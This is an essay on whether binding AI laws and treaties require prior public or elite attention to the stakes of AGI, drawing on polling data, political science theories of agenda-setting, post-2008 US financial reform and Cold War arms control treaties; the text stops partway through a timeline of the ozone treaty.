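# Do AI laws and treaties depend on public and elite attention to the stakes of AGI?

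## The claim that binding AI rules need prior attention

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy disagree about what leads governments to adopt AI laws, regulations and treaties. Many hold that no government will place legal duties on AI developers until its officials or voters understand the stakes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Anyone who believes this will put informing ministers and voters ahead of drafting better rules.

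The usual argument for this claim is based on elections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, wrote in a 2024 communications strategy that elected policymakers want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public calls for it. In a strategy update the same year, MIRI expected that public opinion would have to shift further before the world changed course. Drawing on earlier political science, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elites and institutions settle the outcome when the public ranks an issue low. In the United States, they expected that outcome to favour the technology companies.

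Others focus on what officials know and believe. The head of the think tank CeSIA argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that good safety practices already exist, that companies under competitive pressure do not adopt them, and that governments do not enforce them because the people in charge mostly do not believe the problem is real. The author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This is a guess, and the author tells readers to discount it because CeSIA exists to hold such conversations. Alfour, who started a lobbying programme at the campaign group ControlAI, gave a similar diagnosis in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He thinks the obstacle is that most lay people and policymakers have not heard of AGI or extinction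 risk, so persuasion is the wrong thing to worry about.

In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls this theory "received wisdom" and disputes it. He argues that once voters care strongly about AI, wider moods such as anger about the economy will decide what passes, and the merits of a rule will count for less.

### AGI stakes and binding rules

"AGI stakes" here means the consequences that people claim for AGI. They include loss of human control, in which people could no longer correct or stop the systems they had built, and human extinction. In its one-sentence statement of 2023, the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. People also claim that the first country to develop AGI would gain a decisive national advantage, meaning a lasting lead over its rivals. Experts dispute all of these claims.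 Attention to AGI stakes need not favour rules, since a minister who fears extinction has a reason to restrain developers, while one who fears losing a race has a reason to leave them alone.

A binding rule is a law, regulation or treaty in force that creates legal duties. A pledge or declaration creates none, and a company or government that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment. The European Union's AI Act is binding, while the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 is not. The distinction is not always clear, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, a statute's duties may start years after it passes, and a regulator may never use its powers. The head of CeSIA thinks it entirely plausible that the AI Act will lead to no meaningful penalties, even against companies that plainly fail to comply, unless politicians give the risks more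 weight than they do now.

### Awareness, concern and salience

Arguments about "attention" often run together three things that pollsters measure separately.

Awareness here means having come across the idea that AI could cause human extinction. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* measured it by asking 300 Americans on the online platform Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Anyone who named AI, robots or computers counted as aware. The researchers call the method rough. It misses people who know the argument but think other events are more likely. With 300 respondents, the margin of error is about five points either way, and the online panel may not represent the country well.

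Concern is whether people say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in several polls were concerned about losing control of AI. Answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked about concern only among those who had not called it impossible, so that no one had to assume the danger was real. A person may think a disaster unlikely and still worry about it.

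Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or decide. A survey from The Argument, an American magazine, shows that voters can think a danger is likely without making it a priority. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents called extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

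By those figures, only about two voters in a hundred both ranked AI highly and thought extinction likely. About four more ranked AI highly without thinking extinction likely, so they probably had other concerns in mind, though rounding makes such small numbers unreliable. The title also goes further than the results. Voters who rank the cost of living and health care above AI may still care about AI, and the title's "could end humanity" is a much weaker claim than "likely", the word Jain uses in describing the answers. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little hint of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The Coming AI Backlash* similarly predicts that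 AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election.

The gap between concern and salience appeared earlier, among people who rejected the 2023 extinction statement. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, their most common reason was that other priorities mattered more.

People can support a policy without acting on it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. When the whole sample was offered a choice of real petitions on Change.org, almost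 43% said they would sign one, but about 3% did. A legislator who looks only at the 64% figure will therefore overestimate the political risk of doing nothing.

Salience is the hardest of these to measure. Pollsters usually ask for the "most important problem" facing the country, and Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed why the answer misleads. Take a voter *i* and an issue *j*. The weight that the voter gives the issue, *b*ᵢⱼ, is its importance, and the voter's weights across all issues add up to 1. The gap between what the voter wants, *S*ᵢⱼ, and current policy, *Q*ⱼ, is the degree to which the issue is a problem. An important problem is the product of the two:

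*b*ᵢⱼ × |*S*ᵢⱼ − *Q*ⱼ|ˣ

where the exponent *x*, usually 1 or 2, allows large gaps to count for disproportionately more. The most important problem is whichever issue has the largest product. An issue can therefore matter a great deal to voters and never appear in the answers, because they are content with how things stand. It can also rise or fall in the table when nothing about it has changed, simply because inflation eased or a war began. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, checked whether asking for the most important "issue" solved this. The answers came out strikingly similar, and they concluded that nobody yet had an effective measure of importance. A top-two question like The Argument's has the same defect. It is reasonable evidence that AI was not deciding many votes in June 2026, and weaker evidence about how much voters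 care.

No comparable poll exists for ministers and officials, so their priorities have to be inferred from their speeches, hearings, summit agendas and staffing. The CeSIA essay sorts policymakers into four levels. At level 0 a policymaker knows that serious people see a big problem, at level 1 agrees with them, at level 2 pushes for safety, and at level 3 does so despite some political damage. Only levels 2 and 3 amount to elite salience. A legislator who mentions AGI once in a hearing has shown only awareness.

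### Four versions of the claim

People who say that rules need attention may mean any of four things, and a case that sinks one may leave the others afloat.

The general version of the claim is that any binding AI rule needs prior attention to AI. It would be false if officials had drafted, and a legislature had adopted, even one binding AI rule while neither voters nor senior politicians gave AI much weight. But the civil servants who write a rule always pay attention to its subject, so counting them would make the claim trivially true. The claim is only useful if attention means something more, such as party leaders or ministers treating AI as a priority.

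The narrower, AGI-stakes version of the claim is that rules aimed at the risks of AGI need attention to those risks, and that attention to AI in general is not enough. People can pay attention to AI without paying much attention to AGI. The head of CeSIA counted terms in 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15, "artificial general intelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A keyword count misses paraphrase, but these organisations had made the effort to comment on AI governance. A binding rule would refute this version if it made developers of the most capable models guard against loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, and passed because its backers were worried about something else, such as fraud or child safety.

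Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. They propose using these everyday worries to build demand for structural AI safeguards. If this works, the claim that binding rules need prior attention to the stakes of AGI would be false, at least for the public. People who want public attention for the sake of AGI safety therefore disagree about whether the public must hear about AGI.

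On the elite version, attention among ministers, legislators, officials and their advisers is enough, even without attention from voters. Leicht takes something like this position on international treaties, which he thinks need delicate bargaining out of public view. In its strong form, the claim is that leaders who take the stakes seriously will produce binding rules. A single government that took them seriously but issued only a non-binding declaration would refute it. The modest form is that elites can produce binding rules without public attention, though they may fail. Refuting that would take a whole record of governments adopting binding rules only when voters were also paying attention.

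The opposition version holds that rules AI developers fight need public attention, because only voters can outweigh organised companies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that industry delays rules before anyone writes them, dilutes the drafts and unwinds the laws after they pass. In political scientists' theory of "quiet politics", business tends to win on the subjects that voters ignore. A binding rule would refute the opposition version if it passed with its main duties intact, despite the leading developers' lobbying against it, while voters ranked AI as a low priority. If lobbying removed those duties first, the rule's passage would support the opposition version.

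Public attention may not need to be widespread. In an explainer for Good Authority (2024), a political science site for general readers, Alex Kustov and James Dennison describe "issue publics", small groups who care intensely about one subject and vote, donate and protest accordingly. Such groups help explain why gun control keeps failing in the United States despite majority support. By the same logic, the 6% in The Argument's poll could matter more than the 27%, if they are organised and want the same thing.

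### Questions for each case

Testing these versions means asking the same things of every law, treaty and institution.

- When did drafting begin? The date that counts is the first official mandate or working text, since adoption can follow years later.
- When did attention rise? Issue rankings in polls date the public's attention. Speeches, agendas and legislative time date the attention of elites.
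- Whose attention was it? Voters, heads of government, a committee chair and a handful of advisers are different answers, and they bear on different versions.
- Which stakes did the rule's backers name at the time? What they said afterwards is poorer evidence, because a bill's sponsors have reason to tidy the story.
- Is the rule binding, and is it in force? That includes whether enough states ratified it, whether its duties have started to apply, and whether a later government weakened or repealed it.

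### Why "attention came first" does not settle it

If a law passes months after attention to AI rises, the attention may have produced the law, or one event may have produced both. A new model or an accident, for example, can alarm the public and separately persuade a ministry that its existing rules do not fit the technology. A bill can also raise attention, since it gives journalists something to cover and its sponsors a reason to give interviews. Kustov and Dennison describe a similar chicken-and-egg problem between media coverage and salience, and add that events often drive public priorities more than campaigns do.

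Timing is an especially poor guide to whether AI rules depend on attention. Media, public and government attention jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so every AI rule that a government has adopted since then followed a rise in attention, whether or not the rise contributed to it. Some of those rules were already in draft. For them, the useful question is whether attention sped up their adoption, added or removed chapters, or made little difference.

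A list of enacted laws also leaves out surges of attention that produced no rule, which count against the strong elite version of the claim. Attention may work only in combination with something else, such as prepared proposals. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* advises having proposals ready for when an incident raises political interest, a moment political scientists call a policy window. A surge may produce no rule because no usable draft exists, and that failure would be little evidence of whether attention matters.

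Experiments can show causation, but only for individuals. Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced one raised it by 4 points but, like the optimistic one, made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, so more attention increased demand for policy while reducing readiness to act on it. Researchers can't randomly assign attention to parliaments, so evidence about laws has to come from comparing successive drafts of the same text, places that saw the same surge in attention but legislated differently, and the earlier and later positions of politicians who explained their change at the time.

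## How political science explains when attention turns into law

Political scientists separate two steps in how public problems become laws. First, an issue reaches the agenda when people in government begin to take it seriously. Then a proposal must be adopted, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines as being selected over competing ideas and formally enacted. Many issues reach the agenda without any proposal being adopted.

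American financial reform after the 2008 crisis can illustrate each theory, because attention to banks rose and fell within a decade and the law changed both times. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest rewrite of US financial regulation since the 1930s, on 21 July 2010. On 24 May 2018, President Trump signed a law that released many banks from parts of it. One case can't settle which theory is right, and banks, unlike AI developers, had already been heavily regulated for decades.

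### Multiple streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon spent four years interviewing people who worked on federal health and transport policy to learn why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently, in what he called streams, and that major change becomes possible when someone joins all three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis (2024) describe the theory as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

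In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) lists what leads them to this view: focusing events, indicators such as accident figures, and feedback from existing programmes. In the policy stream, officials, legislative staff and academics circulate and revise ideas, mostly out of public view. The ideas that survive look workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must approve them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and changes in who governs.

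A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or when politics shifts, for instance after an election. Some windows open on schedule, as when a law expires and Congress has to renew it. A "policy entrepreneur", Kingdon's term for someone who invests time and reputation in a proposal, then has to attach that proposal to the problem and to what the people in power want. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone uses them, and that a solution may need to exist beforehand because attention often moves on before anyone can work one out from scratch.

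Kingdon also distinguished between the presidents, cabinet members and senior legislators who set the agenda in public and the specialists who write the options. A jump in public or elite attention could therefore move AI to the top of a government's list and still leave the content of the rules to whoever has a draft. Proposals can also lag behind attention. Schiff studied 63 US federal documents on AI published between 2016 and 2020 and found that they often mentioned ethics but that these statements seldom led to specific measures. He offers the preliminary explanation that some measures were not technically feasible and others clashed with prevailing values.

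US financial regulators missed one window before using another. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, publicly raised the question of regulating privately negotiated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve organised a rescue by private banks. Regulators now had a problem and the beginning of a proposal, but the Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed Born, and in December 2000 Congress put most of these contracts outside her former agency's authority.

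Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had better timing. She proposed an agency to protect consumers of financial products in the summer of 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed. The November 2008 elections gave Democrats the presidency and larger majorities in both chambers. The Treasury put her idea into its reform plan in June 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

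The multiple streams framework fits this story easily, which is partly a weakness. Scholars define its key terms inconsistently, and anyone who knows that a law passed can find a policy window in hindsight. It is more useful to ask a question whose answer could be no, such as whether a detailed draft existed before attention rose.

### Punctuated equilibrium

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones began by observing that most policies barely change from year to year while a few change drastically. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006) that governments, like people, can attend closely to only a few things at a time. They therefore leave most subjects to small communities of specialists, which can all work at once, while Congress and the president take up a handful of issues one after another.

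When a single interest dominates one of these communities, Baumgartner and Jones call it a "policy monopoly". A simple, favourable image of the subject protects the monopoly, which counteracts pressure for change as long as outsiders remain apathetic. The monopoly is in danger when the image changes. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) uses nuclear power as an example. In 1955 Americans believed it would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they were equally sure that it was dangerous. A new image gives newcomers a reason to get involved. They can also choose among venues, since a campaign that fails in Congress may succeed in a court or a state legislature. Each new participant draws in others, so a small event can set off a large change.

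In an example from crime policy that Baumgartner and colleagues discuss, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings had all risen together, while crime itself was rising and riots had hit many cities. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which of the three measures of attention was the primary cause. They argue that an issue must be on the general political agenda for major change to happen, but that this doesn't guarantee change, because reforms are often weakened when legislators make their decisions.

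An essay in the same work by Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson compares Gallup's "most important problem" answers with different kinds of government activity. Government activity matched the public's priorities more closely where acting is easy than where many people have to agree. The Gallup question has the flaw that Wlezien identified, so the match is approximate at best. One committee chair can call a hearing on AI, whereas a federal statute needs majorities in two chambers and usually a president's signature. A rise in hearings is therefore weak evidence that a law will follow.

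Attention can also help an industry. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones distinguished waves of enthusiasm, which create agencies to promote a technology, from waves of criticism, which break up the arrangements that protect it. Nuclear power went through both. Ministers who become excited about AI might respond with subsidies and research institutes, and in a simple count of speeches their excitement would look the same as the rise in elite attention that comes before regulation.

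Finance had something like a policy monopoly before 2008. A few agencies and congressional committees handled it, and the prevailing image was of markets that largely corrected themselves. On 23 October 2008, Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve for 18 years, told a House committee that he had found a flaw in his view of how the world works. As the theory would predict, the president took up bank regulation and Congress created new bodies.

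### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare, harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, concentrated on a particular place or community, and known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The last condition is important because officials and companies usually learn of a problem before the public does and can describe it in their own terms. They lose that advantage in a focusing event. Groups that already wanted change gain new evidence, while those that oppose change try to present the event as a one-off.

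Whether attention turns into law depends on who is already organised. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and in August 1990 Congress passed an oil pollution act after more than a decade of deadlock. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a different result because nuclear power had both committed defenders and committed opponents, and each side used the accident to argue its case. Hurricanes produced less new policy than their damage might suggest, since few organised groups pushed governments to learn from them between storms.

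Lehman's failure meets most of Birkland's conditions, although the crisis had been building for over a year. Long-Term Capital Management's near-collapse was also sudden, but the rescue contained the damage before most voters felt any. A well-managed near miss may therefore lead to less law than a disaster. Some of the AGI stakes would also make poor focusing events. A gradual loss of human control, unlike a cyberattack, might have no date on which everyone noticed it.

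### The issue-attention cycle

If attention creates opportunities to pass laws, it matters how long that attention lasts. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that American interest in a domestic problem usually passes through five stages.

1. Before the problem is publicly recognised, conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, and some experts are alarmed. The public is not.
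2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, brings alarm, together with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. Downs traced this optimism to American political culture.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from large groups, because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. His example was smog, which comes partly from cars that millions want to drive.
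4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid the subject, and the rest are bored. Another issue is usually arriving by then.
5. The problem settles into a long twilight with occasional revivals. It still gets more attention on average than it did before stage 2, and the agencies and programmes that the alarm produced almost always survive.

Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack lasting drama. Bank regulation fits the last two criteria but fits the first less well, because the recession hurt far more people than just bank customers, and US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. That wider harm may be why political interest survived the 22 months between Lehman's failure and the Dodd-Frank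 Act. AI fits the criteria awkwardly. Many people use it and benefit from it, while the harms most people notice so far fall on smaller groups. Extinction would hurt everyone, but nobody is suffering from it now, so nothing in daily life keeps attention on it.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the theory against reorganisations of the US government and found that activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. This supports Downs on timing, but founding or merging agencies is different from imposing duties on companies. His claim about survival is shakier. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s and still existed when he wrote. Congress replaced it within three years of his article and abolished its successor in 1981, although several of its programmes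 continued elsewhere.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's theory covers the long periods after Downs's cycle ends, when voters pay little attention to an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied rules on company takeovers and executive pay in Europe and Japan. Politicians gain little from mastering the details of subjects that voters ignore, so they defer to managers, who know these subjects, and to expert committees, which often include company representatives. Journalists also rely on managers for explanations and quotations. Once voters care, a politician can win support by opposing business, and expertise matters less.

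The theory classifies issues by salience, meaning how much attention voters pay to them, and by whether formal law or informal arrangements govern them. When salience is low and arrangements are informal, companies largely govern themselves. When salience is low and the rules are formal, officials and industry experts negotiate the details. When salience is high and the rules are formal, political parties contest the issue openly. Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers would fall in the first category as long as voters paid them little attention, and technical standards written under an AI statute would fall in the second.

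Financial reform shows both conditions. On 21 January 2010, two days after his party lost a safe Senate seat in Massachusetts, Obama endorsed what became the Volcker rule, which bars banks from most trading on their own account. In April, as regulators sued Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment, Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee and was fighting a primary election, proposed that banks move their derivatives trading out of the units that the government insures. Public anger probably helped both measures, although advisers had been promoting a version of the Volcker rule for a year. Even so, in May 2010 the Senate rejected a cap on the size of the largest banks by 61 votes to 33.

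By the law firm Davis Polk's count, agencies still had to write nearly 400 rules after the Act passed, and five years later they had finished little more than 60% of them. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations made up more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to undo most of Lincoln's provision. Congress passed a version in December 2014 inside a spending bill needed to keep the government open, despite loud opposition from Warren, who was by then a senator.

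The 2018 law went further, raising the size at which a bank automatically faces the Federal Reserve's stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The biggest banks stayed under the strict regime, and the main structure of Dodd-Frank survived. A 2017 House bill that would have dismantled much more never reached a vote in the Senate. Salience probably explains only part of the loosening, since Republicans now controlled the White House and both chambers and small banks had a real complaint about costs.

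In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) revisited the theory after a decade of populist politics and concluded that backroom bargaining had survived. Ireland kept its understandings with American technology companies through years of crisis, and so did Hungary with German carmakers. Unions can do the same, as in Denmark, where union leaders with a place in elite networks bargain quietly and successfully. Low salience may therefore benefit organised insiders of any kind, not only companies.

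The legitimacy of expertise and the unity of business had changed. Populist parties attack experts and elites, and they campaign on issues that divide exporters from domestic firms. Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay even though it was united. It won on inheritance tax by presenting the tax as a threat to small companies, so business can win even when an issue draws wide public attention. In Britain, large banks facing structural reform after the crisis stopped defending their common interests, and each pursued its own. If AI developers split in the same way, a government could play them off against one another.

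Culpepper also doubted that attention still helps the less organised side as it once did. It can do so only if voters get broadly the same news, and partisan outlets now often cover different stories. If only half the country read about an AI accident, business might keep most of its usual advantage.

### The secret Congress argument

Some people who follow the US Congress draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2021, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias coined the term "secret Congress" in the newsletter *Slow Boring* for the substantial bipartisan legislation that passes with little publicity. They argue that once a president or party leader publicly takes up an issue, the other party gains by denying them a victory. The political scientist Frances Lee had earlier found that Senate votes split more along party lines when the president took a position, even on subjects with little ideological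 content, such as science and space. In December 2020, a few weeks after a bitter election, Congress passed a spending bill that restricted surprise medical bills and included a large energy package.

This argument depends a lot on which bills you count. Many quiet bills are minor or have no strong opponents, and would have passed anyway. Lobbyists also read spending bills closely, so they can notice measures that voters miss. The derivatives measure of 2000 and the partial repeal of 2014 both passed as parts of spending bills.

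The Senate votes on finance suggest that public attention helped to produce a stronger law backed mainly by one party, and that lower attention later helped both parties agree on a weaker one. The Dodd-Frank Act passed by 60 to 39 under full public attention, with three Republicans in favour, and needed a large Democratic majority to pass. The rollback passed by 67 to 31, with 16 Democrats in favour, when fewer voters were following bank regulation.

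### What the theories predict for AI rules

Most of these theories come from American cases, and they were not written with AI in mind. Applied to binding AI rules, they suggest the following.

| Theory | Timing | Strength | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Soon after a window opens, if a draft is ready | Depends on the draft and on who promotes it | Uncertain, since a later window may favour repeal |
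| Punctuated equilibrium | In bursts, once AI leaves the specialist bodies | Large changes, in the direction of the new image | New institutions outlast the attention |
| Focusing events | After a sudden, visible harm | Greatest where organised groups already have proposals | Little prediction |
| Issue-attention cycle | During the alarm, before people count the cost | Ambitious at first, then diluted | Agencies survive with less money and interest |
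| Quiet politics | At any time if developers accept the rule, otherwise when voters are watching | Weak when voters are not watching | Duties erode during rule-writing and amendment |
| Secret Congress | When leaders and voters are looking elsewhere | Whatever both parties can accept | Probably good, because both parties voted for the rule |

The disagreement about timing is the easiest to test. Punctuated equilibrium predicts that major AI laws will pass when attention is near its peak, while the secret Congress argument predicts they will pass when attention is low. Minor rules can't settle this, because Baumgartner and Jones expect specialists to make small adjustments all the time.

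Quiet politics and the secret Congress argument conflict less than they appear to, because Bazelon and Yglesias mainly explain whether a bill passes, while Culpepper explains whom it favours. Both would be right if unnoticed AI bills passed easily and contained little that developers disliked. They would conflict only over a bill that passed despite developers' opposition while voters paid little attention, which would also refute the opposition version of the claim.

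Downs, like Baumgartner and Jones, expects institutions to survive, while Culpepper gives reasons to expect their powers to shrink. The financial case fit both expectations up to 2018, since the consumer bureau was still operating but the stricter supervision had narrowed. The bureau's survival came into doubt in 2025, when its acting director told staff in February to stop most work and Congress cut the cap on its funding by nearly half in July. An AI safety institute could likewise keep its name and lose its function, so its budget and legal powers are better evidence of durability than its existence is.

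The theories also differ over whose attention counts. In Culpepper's theory, voters must be paying attention, or politicians must at least think they are. In Kingdon's, a change of government can open a policy window without any public interest in the subject, which fits the elite version of the claim. None of the theories requires the attention to be about the danger that a rule addresses. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs prepare a proposal and then wait for a suitable problem, so a rule designed to prevent loss of control of AI could pass after a fraud scandal. That would refute the version of the claim in which AI rules depend on attention to the stakes of AGI.

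## Weapons and environmental treaties, 1946 to 1997: which ones followed public alarm

Most of these theories describe how a single government acts. A treaty also needs rival governments to agree, and each will ask what it would give up and whether it could catch the others cheating. Six cases from before the AI era show how important attention was compared with those two concerns.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

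After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many Americans expected any future major war to destroy cities and kill millions. Scientists who had built the bomb formed groups to lobby for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They found that domestic pressure led President Truman to endorse international control in late 1945, before his secretary of state had asked Moscow for anything in return.

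In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's supply of bomb materials and run every plant with a military use. Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress and conservatives. Baruch made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept by removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters and seeking a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed that states destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained,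 which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe say the failure had more than enough causes. American officials wanted the bomb to offset larger Soviet forces in Europe. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed Soviet sites that the Americans could then attack.

Public attention had mixed effects. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the atomic secret, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. Reports of Soviet spies in February 1946 reduced support for cooperation. Baruch had also stressed the importance of abolishing the veto so strongly in public that he could hardly compromise on it later. Critics pointed out that a veto would mean little once a treaty had broken down.

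This is evidence against the strong elite version of the claim, that leaders who take the stakes seriously will produce binding rules. Its defenders could reply that leaders took the bomb seriously but not the arms race. Most American policymakers looked no more than a decade or so ahead and expected to keep their lead, and Zaidi and Dafoe think radically greater concern about an arms race might have changed the result. The reply is plausible, but defenders could say the same after any failure, which would make the claim untestable.

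Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case and a poor match for AI. Governments controlled atomic technology, while companies develop most AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb did, whereas many of AI's accident risks are subtle or theoretical. Nuclear activity is also easier to verify. These differences suggest that an AI agreement would be harder to reach, though Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than those of Truman and Stalin.

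### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* dates the idea of a test ban to 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Years of protest against fallout followed, but governments could not agree on inspections. According to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, the Soviet Union would accept only a ban without verification, while the United States and Britain insisted on intrusive checks. The nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

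The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave President Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, a reason to hurry to agree on a nuclear test ban. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections at most, but the Americans wanted more. Kennedy announced new talks in a June 1963 speech, parts of which came from Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who campaigned against testing.

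The negotiators then agreed to leave underground tests out of the treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for on-site inspections. Governments could already detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance. The three powers signed in August, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the strongest of the six cases for the view that treaties follow alarm. Even so, nine years of worry about fallout had not been enough to bring it about, and the signatories gave up little. They moved their tests underground, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing. France and China, which were at earlier stages of building their arsenals, refused to join. The treaty ended the harm that the public had noticed but did not restrain the arms race. According to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial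 Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, public pressure for a full ban declined once fallout was no longer a major concern.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected because earlier agreements had dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. After a six-month National Security Council review concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage, President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971, and states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

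Diplomats did most of this work without much public interest, but chemical and biological weapons were already a major controversy in the United States when Nixon ordered the review. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve agent, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Much of this anger was about chemical weapons, which the convention left for later, but it probably helped to start the review that led to the ban on biological weapons. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that treaties don't need public attention.

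The Soviet Union would accept the Biological Weapons Convention only without verification, and the United States and Britain gave way. The United States could do so because it had already decided to destroy its biological weapons, which it thought it did not need. The convention became binding when it entered into force on 26 March 1975 (Suresh, 2025, *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*). By then the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, was secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme, and it continued to violate the convention for years. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

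### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

The conventional story of the ozone treaty fits the dates badly. In that story, which Pielke sets out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments responded, and industry then invented substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans.

- **1974:** Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.
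- **1978:** The United States bans most CFCs in spray cans.
- **1981:** The UN Environment Programme decides to draft a convention on the ozone layer.
- **22 March 1985:** Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which promises cooperation and sets no limits on CFCs.
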